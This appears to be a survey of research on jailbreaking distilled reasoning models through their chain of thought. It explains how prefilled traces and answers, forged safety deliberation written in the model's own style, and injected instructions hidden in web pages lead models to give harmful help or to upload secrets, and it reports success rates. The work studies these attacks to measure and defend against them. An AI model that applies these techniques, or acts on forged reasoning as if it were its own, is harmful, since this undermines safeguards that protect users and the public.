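# Jailbreaks that exploit chain-of-thought reasoning in distilled reasoning models

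## Reasoning models, distillation and how jailbreaks are measured

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before its final answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known example. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can download. Reasoning greatly improves performance in mathematics and programming, but training a model to do it is expensive. Many developers therefore use distillation, in which they train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, including its full reasoning traces. The resulting distilled reasoning model is usually much smaller than its teacher.

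A jailbreak is an input or intervention that makes a model give harmful help it would otherwise refuse. In reasoning models, attackers can also target the reasoning trace, which older chat models lack. The model's answer depends heavily on this trace, so an attacker can turn a refusal into compliance by inserting text into the trace or making text look like part of it.

Distilled models are a particular concern for two reasons. Many have open weights, and Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) point out in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that whoever runs such a model can switch off the input and output filters that a company would use with a hosted one. Safety then depends mostly on the model's own training. A distilled model also copies its teacher's reasoning without going through all of the teacher's training, so it may refuse harmful requests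 less reliably. This is hard to test because the same model can look fairly safe or very unsafe depending on how a study scores it.

### Prompt, trace and answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position t it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt x and everything written so far:

P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The model picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. In a chat model without reasoning, y₁ is the first word that the user reads, and it leads to a refusal if it is an apology or to help if it is a word of assent. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) argue in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that such a model has no room to deliberate, so it must choose between refusing and complying at the boundary between prompt and response. A chat model can in principle stop halfway through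 an answer, but by then it has given part of the help. Their argument is consistent with earlier work the paper cites, which found that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response.

In a reasoning model, the prompt is followed by a marker that opens the trace, the trace, a marker that closes it, and the answer. The model generates the trace and the answer by the same token-by-token process, so the first word of the answer depends on the prompt and the whole trace. A refusal can therefore begin at the start of the trace, at any sentence within it, or when the model moves from the trace to the answer. A trace may start out helpful and turn to the dangers of the request a thousand words later, or the reverse. Each new token depends on the earlier tokens regardless of who wrote them, so an attacker's text can affect the output in the same way as the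 model's own.

Developers differ on whether they show users the reasoning trace. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI does not reveal the traces of its o-series models, while DeepSeek-R1 displays its trace as part of the response.

### How DeepSeek and Qwen distil their students

The best-known distillation recipe comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The teacher, R1, has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. For mathematics and code, the reward came from checking the final answer. In a first version, R1-Zero, reinforcement learning alone lengthened the reasoning traces and filled them with checking and backtracking. R1's training alternated reinforcement learning with supervised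 fine-tuning, which is training on worked examples.

DeepSeek trained the students only with supervised fine-tuning, on 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each. About 600,000 of these are reasoning problems, nearly all in mathematics or code. DeepSeek had a partly trained version of R1 write several solutions to each problem and kept only the correct ones. That version had not yet gone through the training stage that rewarded safe responses. The other 200,000 or so examples cover writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and come partly from the training data of an earlier chat model, DeepSeek-V3.

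Supervised fine-tuning typically minimises the following quantity, in which the y's are now the tokens of the example, trace and answer together:

loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss falls as the student assigns a higher probability to the next token in the example. It has no separate term for whether the answer is correct or harmless, so the student learns to be correct and harmless only to the extent that the examples are. DeepSeek trained each of six students on the data for two or three passes. It left reinforcement learning to other researchers, although it expected this to improve the students substantially.

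| Student | Starting model | Already an assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Yes |

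The starting model is the student before distillation, here a model from Alibaba's Qwen family or Meta's Llama family. The number before the B is its size in billions of parameters. Only the last model in the table, marked "Instruct", had already been trained as an assistant, including training to refuse. The other five were base models, which continue text and have had no such training. Researchers can therefore test whether distillation weakened the 70B model's refusals by comparing it before and after. The other five had little refusal training to weaken, so a researcher who wants a "before" has to use a related chat model instead.

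DeepSeek's results show why distillation is appealing. The 7B student solved 55.5% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much more general model, solved 9.3%. When DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the 32B starting model, the model solved 47.0%, compared with 72.6% after distillation.

Distilled reasoning models include more than DeepSeek's six students. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that the largest Qwen3 models go through four training stages, two of them reinforcement learning. Six smaller models, including Qwen3-8B, instead go through a two-phase distillation that takes about a tenth of the computing time. The first phase resembles DeepSeek's method, in which the student trains on responses written by the teacher. In the second, the student writes its own responses and is trained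 to match the teacher's token probabilities on the same text. This training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Yamaguchi and colleagues name the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teacher of Qwen3-8B, while the *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives the teacher as either that model or Qwen3-32B. Either way, Qwen3-8B was not itself trained with reinforcement learning. It was trained on text it had generated, including its mistakes, using the teacher's probabilities to correct it. DeepSeek's distilled models were not trained this way, so findings about them may not apply to Qwen3-8B.

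### How researchers score a jailbreak

Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that end in a response judged harmful. Others report a safety score, the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge marks as safe. The two measures often count different things, so subtracting one from 100% doesn't reliably give the other.

Researchers first need requests that a safe model should refuse. Many papers use AdvBench, a repetitive set of 520 machine-written requests, 24 of which ask for bomb-making instructions. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, assembled a more careful set of 313. It has at least 50 requests in each of six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crime, hate and harassment, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. They checked that the leading companies' models refused every request.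 They also chose questions that someone with internet access could answer within an hour, and whose answers can be checked, so that a judge can tell a real answer from a fake one. Struppek and colleagues use StrongREJECT alongside a newer set called ClearHarm, which has 179 requests and concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Next comes the judge, which is nearly always a program, since a single study can produce thousands of responses. The crudest kind searches for stock phrases of refusal and counts everything else as a success. The StrongREJECT judge is a language model with scoring instructions. It notes whether the response refuses (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

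score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0, as does a response that agrees to help but offers nothing specific or believable. A response with s = 4 and c = 5 scores 0.875.

Souly and colleagues compared this judge and several others with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On the 0-to-1 scale, phrase matching overrated responses by 0.48 on average, while the StrongREJECT judge overrated them by 0.01. Phrase matching's ranking of the jailbreak methods correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39), while StrongREJECT's correlated positively (0.85). The researchers' explanation is that jailbreaks that get past a model's refusals also tend to make it less competent, so many apparent successes are useless.

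An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Phrase matching gave it a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions gave it 2.7%. When they read the 50 final responses from one of their three models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Readers can't adjust for such differences by treating some judges as stricter than others, because judges can also disagree about which attack works better. A third judge, a trained classifier, gave the translation attack 62.7% and an attack based on nested fiction 0%, while the language-model judge gave them 2.7% and 37.3%.

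Long traces make judging harder still. Jiang and colleagues had people label responses from six reasoning models, then ran four automated judges on the 272 responses with a clear label. The best judge, a safety classifier called Llama-Guard, agreed with the human label 88.2% of the time, while phrase matching agreed 70.2% of the time. Since even the best judge was wrong on about 12% of responses, a gap of a few points between two models is hard to trust.

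Evaluators of reasoning models, unlike those of chat models, also have to decide whether harmful material in the trace counts when the answer refuses. Jiang and colleagues scored traces and answers separately for R1 and its students. On StrongREJECT requests, both were unsafe in 34.8% of responses. Another 1.7% had an unsafe answer after a safe trace, and 22.4% had a safe answer after an unsafe trace. The attack success rate is thus 36.5% if only the answer counts and 58.9% if the trace counts too. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a similar effect in DeepSeek's own tests on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. Without an outside filter, the teacher's safety score was 58.0% with the trace hidden and 35.0% with it shown. Some of the failures were on requests for copyrighted song lyrics, a milder sort of harm. *Safety in Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), also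 reports that traces are often less safe than the answers that follow them.

For estimating harm, it makes more sense to count harmful content in the trace as well as the answer, because anyone who runs an open-weight student can read its trace. For finding out what turns a refusal into compliance, judging the answer alone is cleaner, and Yamaguchi and colleagues use this measure.

The attack success rate depends on the number of attempts and how they are counted, as well as on the judge. Suppose a tester sends a model five harmful requests, twice each, and the judge marks three of the ten responses as harmful, each to a different request. The attack success rate is 30% if the tester counts harmful responses (3 of 10), but 60% if the tester counts requests that got at least one harmful response (3 of 5).

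The gap widens with more attempts. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if p is 1%, 90 tries raise the chance of at least one success to about 60%. But the formula can mislead when requests differ in difficulty, as real ones do. Jiang and colleagues drew five responses per request from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a 60-request subset of StrongREJECT. They found that 35.3% of the responses were safe, and that 15.0% of the requests got five safe responses. If every response had independently had the same 35.3% chance of being safe, only about 0.5% of the requests (0.353 to the fifth power) would have got five safe responses. So the model refuses some requests quite reliably and answers others nearly every time, and retrying helps an attacker less than the formula would predict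 from the average.

Struppek and colleagues try 23 strategies in five variants each, and count a request as broken if any of the 115 attempts works. This favours the attacker, so to compensate they require two separate judges to both find the response substantially harmful, and they also give the comparison without an attack 115 attempts.

That last precaution is worth looking for in any study with many retries. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2, an older chat model from Meta. With one response per request, no judge found a success. With 100 responses per request, the language-model judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, while the researchers, reading the responses informally, put the figure at about 42%. An attack that reached 50% on this model in 100 tries would therefore have been no better than repeating the unaltered requests, even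 though it would have looked impressive next to the single-try figure of zero.

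## Where foreign text enters the trace and how it steers the answer

An attacker can put text in the user's prompt, in the reasoning trace or at the start of the answer. Anyone with a chat window can write in the prompt. Writing in the trace or the answer is called prefilling. The attacker supplies part of the model's output, and the model continues from that text.

### Points of entry and the access they need

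| Where the foreign text goes | Access needed | What the model still writes |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | An ordinary chat | The whole trace and the whole answer |
| Reasoning trace | An interface that accepts prefilled reasoning, or the weights | Usually the rest of the trace, then the answer |
| Start of the answer | An interface that accepts prefilled output, or the weights | The rest of the answer |

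Someone who runs an open-weight model controls the entire token sequence, including the markers that open and close the trace, so all three entry points are available for every student that DeepSeek has released. They can also edit the weights. Struppek and colleagues tried three models with weights edited to remove refusals, and these gave harmful help on 78% to 98% of requests without prefilling. Prefilling had roughly the same success on the unedited models when the attacker could try every strategy. Because prefilling leaves the weights unchanged, it shows how much the model's own training can withstand.

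Companies that host models differ in which parts of a model's output they let customers supply. Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) compared several interfaces in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*. DeepSeek's interface let a customer supply both the trace and the start of the answer. Anthropic's interface for Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the start of an answer but had no field for the trace. OpenAI's ignored any supplied output and had the model start afresh.

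Foreign text may also enter the trace indirectly. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, point out that some models search the web or run code while they reason. Text from a web page could end up in the trace even if the page's author has no access to the model. They did not test this route.

### Why a forced opening changes what follows

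When an attacker fixes the first k tokens of the output, here marked with a hat, the model's first free choice is token k + 1. It draws that token from

P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

This is the ordinary next-token probability with the attacker's tokens in place of the model's. Nothing in the formula records who wrote them.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that, for a certain harmful request, a model opens its trace compliantly 10% of the time. After such an opening it goes on to comply 95% of the time, and after any other opening 2% of the time. Its overall rate of compliance is

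0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.113

or 11.3%. An attacker who forces the compliant opening raises this to 95%. The model's probabilities are exactly what they were before, but the attacker has removed the 90% of cases in which it would have started differently.

Real attacks may not reach the equivalent of that 95%. The figure applies exactly only to a single request with an opening that the model might have written itself. Across many requests, a model probably writes compliant openings mostly for the milder ones, where it was likely to comply anyway, so forcing the same opening on the worst requests may achieve less. A reasoning model may also turn to refusing later in the trace, and Yamaguchi and colleagues showed that the trace causally influences whether the model refuses.

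Still, distilled students often fail to abandon irrelevant reasoning, even on harmless problems. Yang and colleagues tested five of DeepSeek's students, from 7B to 70B, on mathematics, science and programming problems. They first showed the students a problem with reasoning about an unrelated one, and asked whether the reasoning addressed the right problem. The larger students almost always answered correctly. The researchers then placed the same kind of reasoning at the start of the student's own trace and left the trace open so that the student could recover. Accuracy fell sharply, in the most extreme case by 92% of its original value.

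The researchers read 30 of the 70B student's failures after short insertions. In 28 of them, the student continued in the manner of the irrelevant reasoning. It re-checked its work in 29 of the 30, but only checked steps within the wrong line of thought. A student can therefore judge reasoning correctly when asked about it and still continue that reasoning when it appears in its own trace.

### The same text before and after the model's turn begins

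In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, a Huawei study, Zhen Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the position of foreign text matters. They tested 32 open-weight models from thirteen families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, on five sets of harmful requests. For each request, a separate language model wrote a short imitation of how a reasoning trace might begin if the tested model had already decided to help. The researchers put this text either at the end of the user's prompt or at the start of the model's output, so the two inputs contained the same words and markers in a different order.

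The imitation reasoning raised the average attack success rate by 2.8 percentage points when placed at the end of the prompt if models reasoned before answering, and by 5.0 points if they answered directly. When placed at the start of the output, it raised the rate by 34.6 and 41.4 points, respectively. This text was short and generic, and longer imitations of a model's own safety deliberation can also work in the prompt.

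Part of the large effect comes from the scoring. Li and colleagues counted a response as harmful if either the trace or the answer was unsafe. They give a breakdown for nine reasoning models on SorryBench, one of the five sets of requests, using a more insistent version of the text:

| | Text at end of prompt | Text at start of output |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-model average, trace or answer unsafe | 11.8% | 32.5% |
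| Nine-model average, answer unsafe | 8.5% | 16.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, trace or answer unsafe | 9.0% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, answer unsafe | 7.5% | 22.5% |

When only the answer is judged, the average gap between the two positions shrinks from about 21 points to about 8. The judge also tended to mark traces as unsafe for merely discussing a danger, although the researchers took the majority verdict of nine runs to limit such errors. Position therefore affects these models' traces more than their final answers. The 8B model in the table is a student that DeepSeek released in May 2025, after the original six. Its answers were unsafe about three times as often when the text was in the output rather than the prompt.

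Li and colleagues partly attribute the difference to training. Chat models learn from examples in which a marker separates the user's words from the assistant's, and the training loss covers only the assistant's words. Safety examples mostly pair a harmful request with an immediate refusal. A model therefore learns to judge the text before the marker and continue the text after it. Developers seldom train models on responses that start out harmful and then turn into refusals, so a model tends to treat whatever follows the marker as a correct start to its response.

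Their other reason concerns attention, the operation by which a language model draws on earlier tokens. At each step, attention computes a weighted sum of the information stored at those tokens, with weights that add up to 1. With U for the user's request, A for the attacker's text and S for the markers, the sum is

α_U V_U + α_A V_A + α_S V_S

where each α is a weight and each V the stored information. Suppose the most recent tokens get nearly all the weight. If the attacker's text is in the prompt, the markers come last and the sum is close to V_S. If it is in the output, the attacker's text comes last and the sum is close to V_A, which is more harmful.

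Li and colleagues call this a simplified proof, but it mostly restates the assumption that recent tokens dominate, which they say holds in many models and layers. It also describes only the first few tokens after the attacker's text. A few hundred tokens into a trace, the most recent tokens are the model's own, so the attacker's text must by then act largely through what the model wrote in response to it. The argument from training doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that developers could remedy the weakness by adding the missing examples.

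The researchers also tried their imitation reasoning on commercial models, using AdvBench. Prefilling it raised the attack success rate from 1.7% to 59.6% for DeepSeek V3.2, and from under 2% to over 75% for two Gemini 3 models. The rate rose only from 1.9% to 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed at 0.2% for GPT-5.2. The last two results probably have different explanations. Anthropic's interface accepted the prefilled text, so Claude resisted it. If OpenAI's interface discarded the text, as Brůna and colleagues report, the GPT-5.2 figure doesn't show how that model would have continued it.

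How well a model resists harmful text in the prompt is a poor guide to how well it resists such text in its reasoning trace. Yang and colleagues put a harmful request and a short push to answer it in either the user's prompt or the trace of DeepSeek's distilled models. Larger models resisted better than smaller ones when the text was in the prompt, but the smallest model resisted best when it was in the trace. The two tests are not fully comparable, because the user in the trace test had asked a harmless question, and a model could succeed by simply answering it. Still, a developer who tested only prompts would have concluded that the larger models were safer.

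### Injected reasoning with and without a forced answer

The Huawei study put text at the start of the output, whether that fell in the trace or the answer. Brůna and colleagues, writing in September 2026, varied the trace and the answer separately. They gave 100 AdvBench requests to each of three models under six conditions, for 1,800 cases. The model either began its answer freely or had to continue from a phrase of agreement, which was either generic or named the request. In half the conditions, the researchers also injected reasoning, generated by an uncensored model, that planned how to comply. The table gives the attack success rates.

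| Model | Injected reasoning | Free answer | Generic opening | Specific opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | No | 1% | 78% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Yes | 1% | 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 0% | 19% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Yes | 0% | 65% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Injected reasoning had almost no effect by itself, but it had a large effect on two of the models when combined with a forced opening to the answer. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, adding it raised the success rate of the generic opening from 19% to 65%. If the two effects were additive, the combined success rate would have stayed at 19%.

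One way to make sense of this is to split the probability of a harmful answer into two factors:

P(harmful answer) = P(answer opens with agreement) × P(answer continues harmfully, given that opening)

Forcing the opening sets the first factor to 1, so the measured rate is the second factor. For DeepSeek V4 Flash with the generic opening, injected reasoning raised that factor from 19% to 65%. When the model began freely, none of the 100 requests succeeded, so if the second factor was similar there, the first must have been close to zero. On this reading, the injected plan hardly ever made the model begin to comply, but it made the model much less likely to stop once it had begun. The partial successes fit this reading, since the model started to help and then broke off in 22% of cases with the generic opening alone, but in only 3% when injected reasoning was added.

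Brůna and colleagues attribute the null result to where their injected reasoning stopped. It ended with a complete sentence or with the marker that closes the trace. Many continuations are likely at such a boundary, including the refusals that safety training has made probable. An opening that breaks off mid-sentence leaves far fewer natural continuations, and in most of them the model complies. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure the probabilities. It also can't be complete, because the imitation reasoning in the Huawei study ended in complete sentences too and still had a considerable effect.

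Differences in scoring probably explain some of the disagreement. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the traces of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and two other reasoning models, successful attacks typically produced harmful instructions in the trace, often followed by a refusal in the answer. They counted these cases as successes because the instructions were detailed and well organised. Brůna and colleagues removed the injected text before judging, so a harmful plan they had supplied did not count.

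OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B is a second example of a model that withstands foreign reasoning better than a forced answer. Struppek and colleagues jailbroke it on 25% of requests when they prefilled its trace, and on at least 99% when they left the trace empty and prefilled the answer.

The factorial study used only one set of requests and one automatic judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which graded its own responses as well as the other models'. One of the researchers re-scored 100 responses from a single condition by hand and agreed with the judge on 92. Only DeepSeek's interface gave access to the real trace, so for Gemini and Claude the researchers wrote a made-up block of reasoning into the visible answer, which may affect a model differently from text in its own trace. They tested none of the models DeepSeek distilled from R1, so the near-zero result for injected reasoning may not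 hold for those models.

Claude Haiku 4.5 never exceeded 1%, although its interface accepted the prefilled text. This is consistent with the conditional-probability account, because training can make a refusal likely even after a compliant opening.

Training can also make a model sensitive to signs that someone else wrote the text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* with harmless choices, such as between two kinds of video game, to avoid mistaking an ordinary refusal for recognition. They selected questions on which a model's choice was stable, then inserted text in its output that argued for the opposite choice. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions as foreign, depending on where they were. It never identified its own text as foreign. After inserted reasoning, it moved away from the inserted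 choice 48.6% of the time.

Across models, recognizing foreign text was almost unrelated to resisting it (a correlation of 0.08). A mismatch in style mainly affected recognition, while a conflict with the model's usual choice mainly affected resistance. Models rarely mentioned foreign text unless asked. Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of four models that identified insertions better than chance, but nobody has shown that this is why it resisted the jailbreaks. It could equally have learned to turn back from harmful text regardless of who wrote it.

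### What the model represents while it complies

A prefilled model might comply because the foreign text keeps it from detecting that the request is harmful, or because it continues the text despite detecting the harm. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, July 2026) investigated which by examining the internals of four small chat models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini (3.8B). Kwon repeated some of the tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3-medium (14B). None of these is a reasoning model, so the prefilled text was always the start of an answer.

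Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones at the last token of the prompt. A score near 1 means the activations look like those for a harmful request. Prefilling a short phrase of agreement cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate from 100% to 3%. The requests it now complied with had an average score of 0.975, against 0.055 for harmless requests. Across the four models, the average for these requests ranged from 0.91 to 0.98.

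The prefilled text could not have lowered these scores, because in a language model of this kind, later tokens never change the activations computed for the prompt. Kwon found that the models form a strong representation of harm and comply anyway. The representation still had some influence. When Kwon used a weaker prefill, which Qwen2.5-1.5B resisted on 41 of 70 requests, the requests it refused tended to have higher scores than those it answered.

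To find out how the prefilled text steers the answer, Kwon blocked the first few generated tokens from attending to it. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%. When the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt was blocked instead, the refusal rate was 1%. Blocking attention to the prefilled text later in the response had almost no effect. The early part of the response therefore matters most, although most of the compliance remained even when attention was blocked there.

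Kwon then repeated the experiment on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has had no safety training and so has no refusals to suppress. Blocking early attention to the prefilled text reduced harmful content from 64% to 25% of responses, while the control left it at 64%. The 7B base model behaved similarly. This is good evidence that prefilled text works mainly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue existing text, and does not depend on a mechanism that switches off safety training. However, Kwon's responses were short, and the first half of the measured window covered only about seven generated tokens after the prefilled text. Reasoning traces can run to thousands of tokens, and it is unclear what would count as an early window in them.

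Distilled students can similarly recognise harm without refusing, even when the trace contains no foreign text. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it along reasoning models' own traces, including those of DeepSeek's 7B and 8B students. In models with poor safety, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the trace and levelled off at about the same level as in safer models, then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer. When the researchers cut the trace short and made the model answer, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often.

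The probe may detect harmful subject matter rather than an intention to refuse, because Yin and colleagues trained it on refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to harmless ones. Their stronger evidence comes from intervening in the model. They identified a small set of attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, that suppressed refusal at the end of the trace. Disabling about 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate of poorly aligned models below 10%. The students had evidently kept enough of the information needed to refuse, but it did not reliably reach the first words of the answer.

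## Forged safety deliberation and why models accept it

Some reasoning models write out whether they should help with a request before they answer it. OpenAI trained o4-mini and its open-weight GPT-OSS models to do this through deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to go through the relevant safety policies in its trace. The model reaches a verdict there, and its answer follows that verdict. An attacker can exploit this with forged reasoning, a passage that reads like the model's own finished safety check and concludes that helping is allowed. The model then acts on the forged verdict as if it were its own.

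*H-CoT* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described an early version of the attack, which reused the reasoning that commercial models displayed and in some settings cut refusals from 98% to below 2%. A forged safety check placed in the trace itself can defeat a model that resists cruder text. Struppek and colleagues jailbroke GPT-OSS-120B on 92.2% of requests with a forged assessment that rated the request as safe, compared with 25% for all their generic trace prefills combined.

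It is less obvious why a forgery in the user's prompt should work, since the model still writes its whole trace afterwards and can reject the attacker's argument. The Huawei study's short, generic imitations had little effect when placed in the prompt, but forgeries tailored to the request and to the model's style work far better.

### Forgeries in the user's prompt

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, 2026) tested such forgeries on six OpenAI models: two GPT-OSS models, o4-mini and three versions of GPT-5. For each StrongREJECT request, another language model wrote a passage justifying helping, in the target model's reasoning style. The researchers sent the request and the forgery together in one message and did not retry.

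The attack success rate averaged 60%. It exceeded 80% for o4-mini and both GPT-OSS models, and ranged from 17% to 52% for the GPT-5 models. Plain requests succeeded at most 4% of the time. In Ye and colleagues' example, the model adopts the forged justification in its own trace and gives the harmful answer on that basis.

Forged reasoning also worked when it reached the model through a web page. The researchers asked an agent, a model that can run commands, to summarise 100 Wikipedia pages in which they had hidden an instruction to upload a file of secrets. Most models obeyed the bare instruction 0% to 2% of the time, but GPT-OSS-20B obeyed it 26% of the time. Adding a paragraph of forged reasoning raised the rates to between 56% and 70%. In one transcript, the agent wrote in its own reasoning trace that it should not upload secrets, but then followed the forged reasoning.

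In experiments by Ye and colleagues, a forgery's success depended much more on its style than on the quality of its argument. The researchers wrote forgeries that allowed the request on absurd grounds, such as the colour of the user's shirt, and these succeeded about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%). They then had a language model reword each forgery in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing the features typical of the target model's reasoning. Success fell from 61% to 10%, with sharp drops in all six models. These results are hard to reconcile with the explanation that forgeries work by persuading the model, because better arguments should then work better.

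They also changed one feature of the style at a time. Normalising only the sentence structure cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 26%, replacing a single characteristic phrase cut it to 42%, and changing only the pronouns barely changed it (58%). The exact values are uncertain because Ye and colleagues attribute them to GPT-OSS-20B, but the success rate against that model exceeded 80% in the main experiment, and 61% is the average for all six models.

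The attack also worked on three models from other developers, with success rates of 92% for GLM-4.6, 84% for Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% for MiniMax-M2. Ye and colleagues do not report success rates for plain requests to these models, so it is unclear how much the forgeries added. Kimi-K2-Instruct is a chat model that writes no separate reasoning trace, so it can hardly have mistaken the forgery for its own trace. Something else must contribute there, perhaps a general tendency to accept conclusions already in the text.

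These results describe models from late 2025. In a later write-up, Ye and colleagues report that closed frontier models now mostly resist forged reasoning, apparently because they have learned to distrust text that sounds like reasoning. The researchers consider this a poor remedy because a model that distrusts such text may also stop acting on its real reasoning, which would make its trace a less reliable guide to what it does.

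Other tests suggest this resistance is incomplete. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Strong but Brittle*, put forged plans for a harmful answer into prompts for commercial models and reported success rates of 47% for GPT-5 and 38% for Claude Opus 4.8. They counted any response that scored above 0.1 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1 as a success. The average scores were only 0.23 and 0.14, so many of the successes gave little useful help.

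### How role probes work

Markers in a model's input label each stretch of text as the developer's instructions, the user's message, the model's reasoning, its answer or the output of a tool such as a web browser. Ye and colleagues argue that models identify a text's role more from how it sounds than from these markers, which they call role confusion. On this account, forged reasoning works because the model treats it as its own reasoning, which it has learned to act on without checking again.

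To test this, the researchers needed to measure which role a model internally assigns to each token. For each model, they trained a probe on 250 passages of web text, wrapping every passage in the markers of each of the five roles in turn so that the five copies differed only in their markers. In ordinary conversations, the style of a text always matches its markers (text marked as reasoning also sounds like reasoning), so a probe trained on them could learn to detect either one.

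They then trained a linear probe to predict the role from hₜ, the model's activations at token t, usually in a middle layer. A probe of this kind has a weight vector w and a constant b for each role, and typically computes

P(role r | hₜ) = exp(wᵣ · hₜ + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · hₜ + bₛ)

where the sum runs over all five roles. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the reasoning role a token's "CoTness", after chain of thought, and the probability of the user role its "Userness".

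They first applied the probe to a short conversation with GPT-OSS-20B about growing tomatoes:

| Markers in the conversation | Average CoTness of the model's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct markers | 85% |
| No markers | 83% |
| Everything marked as the user's message | 85% |

In the last case, the reasoning had a Userness of only 2%, although its markers said that the user had written it.

The probe learned only the effect of markers, not the style of reasoning. So if reasoning-style text scores 85% inside user markers, its style must shift the model's activations in much the same direction as a reasoning marker would, and far enough to outweigh the user markers. An attacker who can't insert a reasoning marker can then get a similar internal effect by imitating the style.

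The direct evidence for this is narrower than the theory. The 85% comes from one conversation with one model. Ye and colleagues ran a larger test on 200 conversations and four models, but it covered user and assistant text placed inside tool markers, not reasoning. In that test, user text kept a Userness of 76% to 88%. In their write-up, they add that all the models they tested separate the user and assistant roles well, but fewer separate out the reasoning role, and that GPT-OSS-20B does so unusually well.

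A linear probe also reads only one direction per role. The model may encode the true marker elsewhere in its activations but make little use of it. The experiment therefore shows that style dominates the signal the probe reads, but it can't show that the activations no longer encode the marker.

The probe's readings correlate with the forgeries' success. In the StrongREJECT experiment, forgeries had an average CoTness of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the reworded forgeries. When the researchers sorted 626 forgeries by CoTness, success rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. But the 626 included both original and reworded versions. Rewording lowers both CoTness and success, so a steep rise would appear even if rewording reduced success for some reason other than lower CoTness.

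A second experiment is more convincing on this point. Ye and colleagues kept a hidden command fixed and introduced it in 212 ways, some of which declared that the user had written it. Over 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2% at the lowest Userness to 70% at the highest. Higher Userness also predicted success when comparing only the introductions that made this declaration. This supports role confusion in general, although the experiment tested the user's role.

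Gupta and Tembey, both of the security company Operant AI, tested an adapted role probe on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B (*Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, October 2026). They used 2,000 prompts per model with instructions hidden in outside text, and measured how strongly the model represented that text as the developer's instructions. A random successful attack scored higher than a random harmless prompt 82% of the time on Qwen and 80% on Gemma, compared with 63% and 76% for failed attacks, where chance is 50%.

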